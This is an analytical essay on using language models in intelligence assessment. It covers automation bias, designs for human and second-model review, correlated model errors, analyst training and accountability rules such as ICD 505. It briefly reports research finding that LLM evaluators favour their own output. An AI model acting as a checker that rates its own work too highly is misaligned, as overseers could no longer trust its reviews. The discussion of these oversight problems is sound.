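A model could do part of this work. It can find a report's date, pick out what the report says about the source's access, and flag articles that share unusual phrases. It can judge a source's motives and the risk of deception only as well as the material allows. If the case officer's doubts about a source are in a file the model wasn't given, or only in the officer's head, the model's rating won't reflect them.

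Two of the experiments above tested a related skill. Michael and colleagues gave models ready-made answers, about half of them false, and asked how likely each was to be correct. The models tended to be overconfident. The experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggests that a model might also rate the support for a judgement more highly if it had drafted the judgement itself. But both experiments used questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a model would rate a dockworker's story. Aghaebe and colleagues found that many summarising systems favour the majority view, which is another reason to expect models to misjudge ten copies of one report.

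A service can test whether a model distinguishes repeated reports from independent evidence. It can ask the model to rate the evidence from one report, then add nine reworded copies and ask again. The rating should not change. If the service replaces the copies with nine reports from separate sources, the rating should rise. The service can also give the model old files in which analysts have already traced every report, and count how often it finds the right number of independent origins.

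Testing the whole rating is harder because it requires agreement on the right rating. US agencies have disagreed about the criteria, so the service would have to choose a fixed set, such as the three British categories, and have at least two analysts rate each file separately. It should also check whether the model gives almost everything the same rating. If analysts defaulted to "moderate" in most past assessments, a model trained on those assessments could usually match the analysts' ratings without examining the evidence.

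*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when non-AI sources corroborated it. This preference is sensible, but an analyst's own note does not corroborate a model's output if both rely on the same news agency story. The paper also recommends that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the British office behind the Probability Yardstick, develop guidance and standard terms for the uncertainty in such intelligence.

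Until a model passes these tests on a service's own files, it can list dates, sources' stated access and suspected copies, but an analyst should rate the evidence.

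## Does human review catch the model's errors?

Most plans for using language models in analysis rely on a person to check the output. In the expected-cost rule, d is the share of the model's errors that this check catches.

The main threat to d is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong output, as when an analyst copies a misread date into an assessment. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when an analyst never asks about insurance premiums because the model's summary left them out.

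### Why attention falls when errors are rare

Suppose a model's drafts about the strait each contain 50 claims, one of which is wrong. A reviewer who opens every source link will find that 49 confirm the draft. By the third draft, opening the links feels like a waste of time. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes work from 2010 that explains automation bias in this way, as a result of how people divide limited attention. The paper adds that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot to think about.

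Reliable machines can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model cuts the error rate from 5 to 1 per cent, but reviewers relax and d, the share of errors they catch, falls from 70 to 30 per cent. The share of claims still wrong after review falls from 1.5 to 0.7 per cent, but it would have fallen to 0.3 per cent if d had stayed at 70 per cent. The team is better off, although review now contributes much less.

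Effort also affects whether people correct errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people also defer more when an output is harder to verify. Judgements about a foreign government's intentions are hard to verify, so review is likely to be weakest for them, although a team would most like to rely on it there.

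Well-written errors may also be harder to notice, because a fluent sentence gives the reader no reason to stop and check it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes it as plausible that generative models increase automation bias for this reason, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Trials with soldiers and cadets

Few public trials have involved intelligence, security or foresight staff. Neither of the two closest trials had working analysts look for errors in a language model's draft.

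Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 soldiers 50 press articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. Most or all of the soldiers came from a master's course in intelligence. Fourteen had a tool that answered questions with references, summarised articles and highlighted names and places. The other 15 had the same interface with a keyword search. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer questions and five minutes to rate the probability of various statements. Seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average, supplied the answers that counted as correct.

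The soldiers with the tool scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for the others, and their probabilities were closer to the experts'. They gained most on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. There was no clear difference on questions that needed an argument. The groups were small, and one of the four researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, an AI company. The trial shows that such a tool can help people who are short of time, but it cannot show how many errors the soldiers would have caught, because the researchers planted none.

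One hint that people catch some errors is that three soldiers stopped using the name-highlighting feature because it made mistakes such as labelling people as places. Those mistakes are easy to see, but a reader can't tell from a summary alone that it has dropped "may have" from a sentence in the source.

Kahn and colleagues did test wrong advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, described to them as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

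When the AI advice was wrong and the aircraft's features were visible, cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of cases and the public in 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for other differences. These rates seem to include cases in which the person had already made the same mistake and so could not switch to it, which means that people who started with the right answer probably switched more often. Cadets were also, sensibly, more willing to change their answer when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested.

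Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training may explain the difference, but they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered for the survey, and the two samples were taken three years apart, while the public was being exposed to AI. Matching an aircraft's wings to a guide is also much easier than checking a paragraph about a foreign navy. The design could not measure errors of omission.

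*Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Department of the Air Force, recommends that analysts learn to use the limits of an AI system's training data to anticipate how it will fail. For example, a reviewer who knows that a model has seen little text in a port authority's language could check claims from that port first. This is good advice for directing scarce attention, but it is based on an analysis of the department's needs, not a trial of reviewers. It also does little to help reviewers catch errors nobody anticipated.

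### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two improved results where people were better than the AI, and made them worse where the AI was better.

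Those experiments are now old, but the pattern has persisted. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. In the version of 26 October 2026, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average can be used to predict the result in a particular intelligence unit.

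A service that compares analysts who use a model with analysts who don't will therefore probably see an improvement. But it will not learn whether the analysts' review improved or damaged the model's output unless it also scores the model alone.

The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This was an exploratory comparison between experiments, so other differences between them could explain the result. If dividing the work does help, an analyst might contribute more by letting the model extract dates and tracing the origin of the key reports than by reading over everything the model wrote.

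### What doctors do with wrong advice

Most of the recent trials with professionals come from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

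The published counts make it possible to work out what the physicians did with the assistant's right and wrong answers:

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 | 128 |
| **Total** | **644** | **92** | **736** |

The assistant was right 87.5 per cent of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. They avoided only 31 of its 92 errors, which makes d about 34 per cent, and they gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where it was right. The expected-cost rule has no term for errors that reviewers introduce. A team that wants to include them can subtract them from the errors that reviewers remove.

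The assistant's citations helped physicians in some cases and misled them in others. In 48 cases, the physician started with the right answer and the assistant gave a wrong one. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the wrong one, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, they suggest that a source link gives little protection when the passage looks relevant but does not settle the question.

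Training people to use AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

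Physicians offered model recommendations without inserted errors scored 84.9 per cent, and those offered recommendations with inserted errors scored 73.3 per cent. Consulting the model was optional, but about 70 per cent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The model is now out of date, but that matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not help enough to prevent the gap in scores.

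The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In several of the nine, the participants were paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake. In all of the other four, experts did tasks that resembled their jobs. Analysts who answer for their work may therefore check a model's output more carefully than the participants in many experiments did. But the physicians in the two trials above were also experts working on familiar material, though no patient depended on their answers.

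### Six ways to review a draft

A team can organise review in several ways, and reviewers find different errors with each. The times below are rough assumptions for a two-page draft with 30 claims.

| Review design | What it can find | What it tends to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the finished text | Contradictions and implausible statements | Plausible errors and omissions | 5 minutes |
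| Checking each claim against its passage | Unsupported claims and lost hedges | Omissions and unreliable sources | 30 minutes |
| Judging before seeing the model's answer | Weak conclusions and missing explanations | Errors the analyst also makes | 2 hours |
| Planting errors | Reviewers who have stopped checking | Kinds of error nobody planted | 10 minutes |
| Auditing 3 claims at random | A rising error rate, over many drafts | Most individual errors | 3 minutes |
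| Using a second model | Wrong names, dates and quotations | Errors both models make | Pennies |

Reading the finished text is the way to cover the whole draft that takes a person the least effort, and it is also the easiest to mistake for a real check. Nothing in the trials above suggests that it works well, and the reviewer sees only what the model included. Reading alone is adequate for a background note that nobody will act on.

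There is better evidence for checking each claim. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when verifying an answer is easy compared with doing the task. Linking each claim to the exact source passage meets that condition. The software should also make amending a claim as quick as accepting it, because effort affected the results of the labelling experiment.

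The dermatology trial also suggests having reviewers read the passage and note what it establishes before the software shows them the model's claim. A reviewer who reads "The ministry has ordered the tankers to leave" first will look for an order in the passage. This change would make review take longer, perhaps an hour for 30 claims, and nobody seems to have tested it on intelligence reporting. A team could try it on the claims behind its key judgements.

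It is less clear whether reviewers should see the model's reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which physicians who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were about 12 percentage points more accurate than those without a model, while those who saw its ordinary output were only 5 points more accurate. Reasoning gives reviewers more places to notice a mistake, but it also makes a wrong answer more convincing. A team can find out which effect is larger by having reviewers check drafts that contain known errors, with and without the reasoning.

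Judging first means that the analyst writes a conclusion before opening the model's version. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it does not remove it, since both the cadets and the dermatologists answered first and some still gave up correct answers. The evidence on the order of work is also mixed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested diagnostic workflows with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but neither workflow clearly beat the AI alone. Judging first saves little time because the analyst still has to do most of the work, so it makes sense only for the few conclusions that matter most.

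A manager can measure d directly by planting errors in drafts, much as planted reports are used to measure recall in triage. Somebody changes "may have ordered" to "has ordered" in one draft and moves a date by a week in another, and the software counts how many of these changes the reviewers find. If they find 30 out of 50, d for errors of that kind is probably between 46 and 72 per cent. The software must block the release of a draft until it has restored the original wording wherever an error was planted.

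Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, because it makes errors less rare. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage for the same reason. The trial in Pakistan shows that planted errors can reveal a weakness, but it did not test whether planting them regularly makes reviewers more careful. Reviewers could resent being tested this way or learn to recognise the planter's style, so a manager should explain the practice beforehand and use real errors from the claim log.

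In a random audit, a second analyst rechecks a few approved claims from each draft, as with the claim log. Auditing 3 claims in 30 will find only about a tenth of the errors that remain in that draft, so an audit cannot make a particular assessment safe. Over 100 drafts it covers 300 claims, enough to show whether errors are getting through more often. The auditor should not see the first reviewer's decision. Audits may also make the first review better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this indirectly, reporting that automation bias seems to vary with accountability.

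### Why two models can make the same mistake

A second model can compare every claim with its passage, at almost no cost and without the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. Its main weakness as a reviewer is that its errors are often related to the first model's, for several reasons.

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so models from different companies can repeat the same false claim if it is common online. Some developers also train on other models' output. Two models may also receive the same faulty instruction, or the same set of passages with the decisive report missing. Some sentences are easy for any reader to misread in the same way. For example, if a report calls one man "Commander Daran" and, in the next paragraph, calls his brother "Captain Daran", both models may treat them as one person.

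A model may also rate its own writing too highly. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), which evaluates models as checkers, cites a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng titled "LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations". Using a different developer's model as the checker should reduce this bias but may leave the other causes in place. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, AI agents extracted the data and an agent from another model family checked a sample. The two largely agreed, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that models from different families may still make similar errors, and their own check covered only 30 papers at each stage.

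When a second model misses the same errors as the first, the human reviewer may also become less likely to catch them. Suppose 1,000 claims contain 20 errors. A reviewer working alone catches 60 per cent of them, which leaves 8. The team then adds a second model that misses the 10 errors it shares with the first and catches 8 of the other 10, leaving 12. If the reviewer sees "no problems found" beside those 12, checks less carefully and catches only 30 per cent, about 8 errors remain, the same as without the second model.

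These numbers are invented, but a team can measure the real ones by giving both models the same file of known errors and counting how many both miss. In daily use, the second model should receive the claim and the full source document, without the first model's reasoning or any sign of who wrote the claim. The reviewer should see the second model's warnings but no mark of approval on the other claims. Ordinary software is better than a second model for any check it can handle, such as matching quotations, because it won't share a model's misunderstanding.

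### How will junior analysts learn to validate?

Junior analysts learn by extracting facts and writing first drafts, and both jobs are among the first that models take over. Reading 500 reports from case officers teaches an analyst how the officers phrase doubt and which newsletters copy one another, so an analyst who has seen only the model's version may not know what to look for.

A 2023 experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* found that very experienced reviewers caught more wrong suggestions than inexperienced ones but still missed most of them. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced readers,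 it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

If models take over the work that gives analysts experience, in ten years a service could have senior reviewers who perform more like the first group. However, the experiment compared people with different amounts of experience and did not observe anyone losing a skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees who use models as "answer engines" may become worse at forming their own hypotheses, but the warnings it cites come largely from opinion pieces and surveys. *Trusting the Tool* cites more direct evidence from knowledge work, where fluent assistance left people feeling they understood a subject well although they had learned the least.

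Services can, however, redesign training. An analyst who has already extracted hundreds of dates learns very little from extracting another, and nobody has shown that clerical work is the best way to learn judgement. Trainees could instead review files with known errors and see the answers immediately, which would give them more practice in a week than several months of ordinary reviewing. Warren and colleagues want the Air Force to plan for the loss of analysts' skills, and suggest building datasets that help train analysts to recognise useful information.

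Medical schools have begun to try this. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year students heard a lecture on the limits of AI, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. They were more accurate with the chatbot. The exercise is practical and makes students notice how the AI changed their minds, but higher accuracy with help doesn't show that they learned to catch its errors. The physicians in Pakistan had also been taught about AI's weaknesses. Reviewers who know that a model can be wrong still need to know the subject well enough to find its errors.

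New analysts should therefore extract facts and write drafts without a model for their first few months, preferably using closed files whose outcomes the service knows. They can then review drafts with planted errors, and later work unaided for perhaps one day a month. That day takes up about 5 per cent of an analyst's time, which any estimate of what delegation saves should take into account.

Twice a year, the service can give each analyst one file to analyse alone and one model-written draft to correct. If analysts become slower at extraction but still find the errors in the draft, the lost skill may not matter much. If they also find fewer errors, the service should give them back some of the delegated work.

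## Who answers for an assessment a model helped to write?

Somebody still has to answer for an error that a reviewer misses, and risk ownership means being the named person or office that does. The owner of the assessment of the strait decides that it is good enough for the minister to act on, accepts the consequences if it is wrong, and responds to challenges.

The owner of an assessment need not have done the work. A tanker captain who leaves the bridge to the second officer still answers to the shipping company if the ship runs aground. A service can likewise let a model extract dates and draft the background, but a person must remain responsible for both. The service can withdraw a faulty model, but a parliamentary committee cannot call the model to testify. A person who might be called has a reason to check the assessment more carefully before signing it.

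techUK's *Large language models and intelligence analysis*, written when GPT-4 was new, compares a model to an extremely junior analyst whose drafts need supervision and heavy revision. Models have improved a great deal since, but the comparison still puts responsibility in the right place, because nobody excuses a bad assessment on the grounds that a trainee drafted it. It is less apt in another respect. A manager can ask a trainee why she ignored the dockyard clerk's account and expect the real reason, which a model's explanation may not provide.

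The minister answers for the decision, and the service answers for whether its assessment was a reasonable reading of the evidence. Suppose the service reports a 20 per cent chance that the strait will close, and the minister keeps the warships in port. If the strait then closes, the service has not necessarily made a mistake, since events with a 20 per cent chance happen one time in five. A service that punishes the owners of assessments for every bad outcome will get vague assessments. It should judge owners by what they knew and checked at the time, which a claim log can record.

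### Deloitte's refund in Australia

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had commissioned the report from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

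Deloitte paid the refund, not the company that made the model. Deloitte had put its name on the report, so the department knew whom to hold responsible. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed, but readers could no longer assume that anyone had checked the supporting evidence, so they had less reason to trust either.

The department had also accepted and published the report without noticing the false references. An outsider found them because the report was public and he knew the subject. A secret assessment has few readers like him, and many of the people who receive it cannot open its sources. An intelligence service therefore has to challenge its own assessments, for example by giving a second team full access to the sources and asking it to look for faults.

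### What ICD 505 requires

ICD 505, ODNI's directive on artificial intelligence, says staff "shall remain responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes derived from AI. Staff must be able to review and challenge a system's findings, and to reject or replace them when appropriate. Agencies must audit their AI systems periodically and, as far as practicable, keep data traceable from a system's inputs to its outputs. They must also have a process for identifying who is accountable when a system produces inaccurate output.

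The directive's accountability sentence covers personnel in general, so an agency could formally comply without naming anyone as responsible for a particular assessment. ODNI's original text makes a chief AI officer for all the agencies accountable for implementing the directive, and gives each agency its own chief AI officer to oversee its systems. These officials are responsible for the tools and the rules, but not for the conclusions of individual assessments.

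Most of the directive also does not apply to free public AI tools that staff use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asks a free chatbot for possible explanations of the harbour activity would have no duty under ICD 505 to disclose this to readers. The ordinary tradecraft standards would still apply to the finished assessment, so the analyst would remain answerable for its quality.

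### Is the directive still in force?

ODNI signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025. It later removed references to diversity programmes that President Trump had ended, but did not change the wording on staff accountability.

A larger change came on 5 June 2026, when Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinds National Security Memorandum-25, the 2024 document that ICD 505 still relies on for its impact assessments and for the minimum content of its risk management framework. The directive's provisions on accountability, disclosure and the right to reject AI findings do not depend on the rescinded memorandum.

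The new memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a replacement policy on governing AI in national security systems. Agencies must then update their own rules. In March, ODNI was already drafting a framework to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 505 in April 2026, with a note that the agencies' policies were under review. A copy on ODNI's archive site in late July also included it, but an archive may not reflect later changes. In November, the agencies' public page *SI Ethics*, which now uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI, still listed a governance framework with the same title, apart from that term, as the one issued alongside the rescinded memorandum. These pages suggest that ODNI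 had not replaced ICD 505 by the summer, but they do not prove it, and a revision seems likely.

NSPM-11's accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), says the memorandum preserves clear lines of accountability. The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Their dispute concerns civil liberties, and on either reading the clause would not cover someone who misjudged the evidence about sea mines in good faith.

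### What US law adds

The related statute, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for AI policy across the agencies. According to the text on congress.wiki, it requires minimum guidelines for monitoring models, deciding when to retrain or retire them, and auditing them.

Congress amended the statute in December 2025. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) gives each agency's chief AI officer a legal basis and requires agency heads to track how well their AI performs. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* extends the director's policies to publicly available models that agencies run on classified networks and requires testing standards in proportion to risk.

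The statute does not require that analysts answer for AI-assisted work or that recipients be told about it. Both duties come from ICD 505, which the director can change without asking Congress.

That could change. A House committee approved an intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 that would create a chief AI officer for all the agencies (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026). The Senate committee's version includes measures on transparency and accountability in the agencies' use of AI (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*).

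Departments can also weaken their own rules. In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI policy, which covers its intelligence units. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* explains that the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the policy, including bans on particular uses, after consulting the relevant officials and documenting the reasons. Waivers still have to comply with the law and government-wide policy. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that waivers need no independent review and never expire. ICD 505 is somewhat stricter about waivers of its minimum risk practices. Agencies normally have to report each waiver within three days to the chief AI officer for all the agencies.

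If an official waives a test of a model and the model then misreads a report, the analyst who signed the assessment should not answer for the error alone. The waiver should name the official and be filed where the analyst can see it.

### Rules in Australia and the European Union

Australia's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* took effect in September 2024 and requires agencies to designate officials who are accountable for carrying it out. An updated version from December 2025 also requires an accountable owner for each AI use that meets certain criteria. This requirement is closer to risk ownership than a general statement about personnel is. But the policy excludes the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community, so it would apply to a foresight team in the transport department studying a strait but not to an intelligence analyst studying the same strait.

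The EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion for AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private company. Because the use must be exclusive, the Act does cover an intelligence tool that a ministry also uses for ordinary civilian work.

The EU AI Act usually covers foresight units in the EU, though it places few obligations on using AI for drafting and clustering. It does require anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. ICD 505 has no such exception, so a US agency must tell recipients about substantial AI influence even if an analyst has checked every line.

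### What to tell the people who rely on it

ICD 505 suggests a watermark as one way to inform recipients that a model was used. Agencies can leave out the notice for operational reasons, for security, or to protect sources and methods. These exceptions are reasonable. A label on a translated intercept, for example, could reveal to an opponent's spy which languages the service can process by machine. But the exceptions could cover much of what an intelligence service sends out, so the service should record its reason each time it omits the notice. It may also be able to tell the minister in person what it leaves off the written copy.

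Agencies also have to decide when AI has "substantially influenced" an assessment. If a model translated one minor article out of forty, the minister would learn almost nothing from a warning on the whole assessment. If nearly every assessment carries the same warning, readers will stop noticing it. A better test is whether a key judgement could change if the model's contribution were wrong.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* (2024) examines how to present such intelligence to senior officials. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. The researchers gathered evidence from UK assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other government departments over seven months in 2023 and 2024. They found AI valuable to analysts, but warned that it could worsen existing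 problems with bias and uncertainty and make the limits of an assessment harder to explain.

Besides standard terms for uncertainty, they recommended training for analysts and decision-makers, a programme to accredit AI systems, and short optional briefings before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI-enriched intelligence. These recommendations are still sensible, although the study predates today's models and drew on officials' views and experience rather than a trial of whether better disclosure leads to better decisions. Ministers cannot test a model themselves, and accreditation would let them rely on someone who has. The accreditation would have to name the task and the model version, because a system that translates well may be poor at judging intent.

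The service still has to decide whether an assessment is good enough to send, even if it discloses that a model helped to write it. A footnote warning that AI may have made mistakes gives the minister no way to find them, so disclosure does not pass the risk to the reader.

### When sign-off becomes a formality

A manager can approve far more drafts than they can check. Suppose a manager has two hours a day for review and needs 30 minutes to check every claim in a two-page draft. They can check four drafts a day, which may be enough while analysts write everything themselves. If models let the team produce 20 drafts a day, the manager has six minutes for each, which is about long enough to read it through. All 20 go out with the manager's approval, even though the manager didn't have time to check every claim in them.

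The head of an agency has always approved assessments without opening the sources, and answers for having chosen and supervised the people who did. This works only if someone further down has read the evidence. When analysts wrote the drafts, the manager relied on someone who had read the reports. If the analyst has read only a model's summary and expects the manager to catch any mistakes, while the manager assumes the analyst has read the reports, both approve the assessment without knowing what is in them.

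A service can look for signs of this in its records. Suppose audits show that 2 per cent of the drafts reaching the manager have a serious fault, and the manager has approved 300 in a row without changes. If the faults are independent, the chance that all 300 were sound is about 0.2 per cent (0.98³⁰⁰), so the manager has almost certainly approved at least one faulty draft.

The service then has to reduce what each signature covers or add more people who can sign. The manager could check only the claims behind the key judgements. If a draft takes five minutes to read and has six of these claims, each taking a minute to check, the manager spends 11 minutes on it and can properly approve ten drafts a day. An experienced analyst could take responsibility for the other ten. Routine background notes don't need individual signatures. A named manager can instead take responsibility for the procedure,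 answering for its measured error rate and for stopping it when that rate rises.

### What a real owner needs

The owner of an assessment needs the authority to refuse a model's work. ICD 505 gives staff the right to reject a model's findings, but they can hardly use it if the minister's meeting starts in ten minutes and the only draft is the model's. The owner must be able to delay an assessment, issue it with a judgement left out, ask collectors for more reporting, or stop using a model for a task. An owner who needs permission from the manager responsible for increasing AI use does not really have this authority.

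The service also has to set aside time for the owner to review assessments before it decides how many to produce. Otherwise a faster model adds to the drafts waiting for review, and the owner has to check them in whatever time is left.

Finally, the owner needs enough information to disagree with the draft. The claim log and the separate ratings of extraction and evidence provide most of it, but the owner also needs to know whether any colleague objected. If a key judgement depends on a source inside the naval ministry whose reports the owner is not cleared to read, the owner cannot decide whether the judgement is sound. The service should then either clear the owner or have someone with access share ownership of that judgement.

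Foresight units face a different problem, because whoever signs a study of shipping in 2050 will probably have left long before then. The unit should own the study, rather than the person who signs it, so that someone can still explain the assumptions when a later minister asks. The unit can answer for the study's methods and sources immediately.

### The risk of moving too slowly

Meeting all these conditions takes time, and the CIA's leadership regards slow adoption as a danger in itself. Ratcliffe says that before he became director, the agency could take up to 24 months to acquire a new technology for wide use, and then at least nine more to assess its security. The process often took three years or more, and by then the technology was out of date. At that pace, an agency that chose GPT-4 in 2023 would have received it in 2026. He wants most acquisitions completed within six months, and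 says the agency has made nearly 400 in that time.

His argument is strong where a model has done better than people in tests, as in the screening study described earlier. A manager who decides not to use a proven triage model is also responsible for a risk, because people will miss reports that the model would have found. The Turing researchers similarly warned that failing to adopt AI could undermine the authority of intelligence assessments.

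But most of the delay Ratcliffe describes came from buying and approving technology, and an agency can speed up both without giving reviewers less time. The number of purchases also measures how fast the agency is buying, not whether its assessments have improved. He says the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which had a window of minutes, proves that intelligence must be clear when it is needed, but he does not say that AI provided that clarity.

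Reviewing assessments takes time as well. The Cipher Brief notes that an analyst may get a model's results in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies' comments, source validation or approval. Validating sources helps make an assessment reliable, but leaving a draft unread in a manager's inbox does not improve it. Ratcliffe also wants to delegate authority to the lowest possible level, so that the people closest to an issue make the key decisions. Doing this for assessments could shorten the wait for approval and make people who know the evidence responsible for them, provided those people are also free to withhold approval.

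In an emergency, an owner can openly accept the risk of using an unchecked result. Suppose a model translates an intercepted message as an order for the navy to close the strait before dawn. The ministry's cargo will enter the strait in two hours, but no linguist can check the translation for three. In the earlier example, rerouting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a closure was above 4 per cent, so the duty officer should send the warning even if the model has probably misread the order. The officer should state in the warning that no person has checked the translation and when somebody will. The officer then answers for sending the warning unchecked, and the minister knows that it is unchecked.
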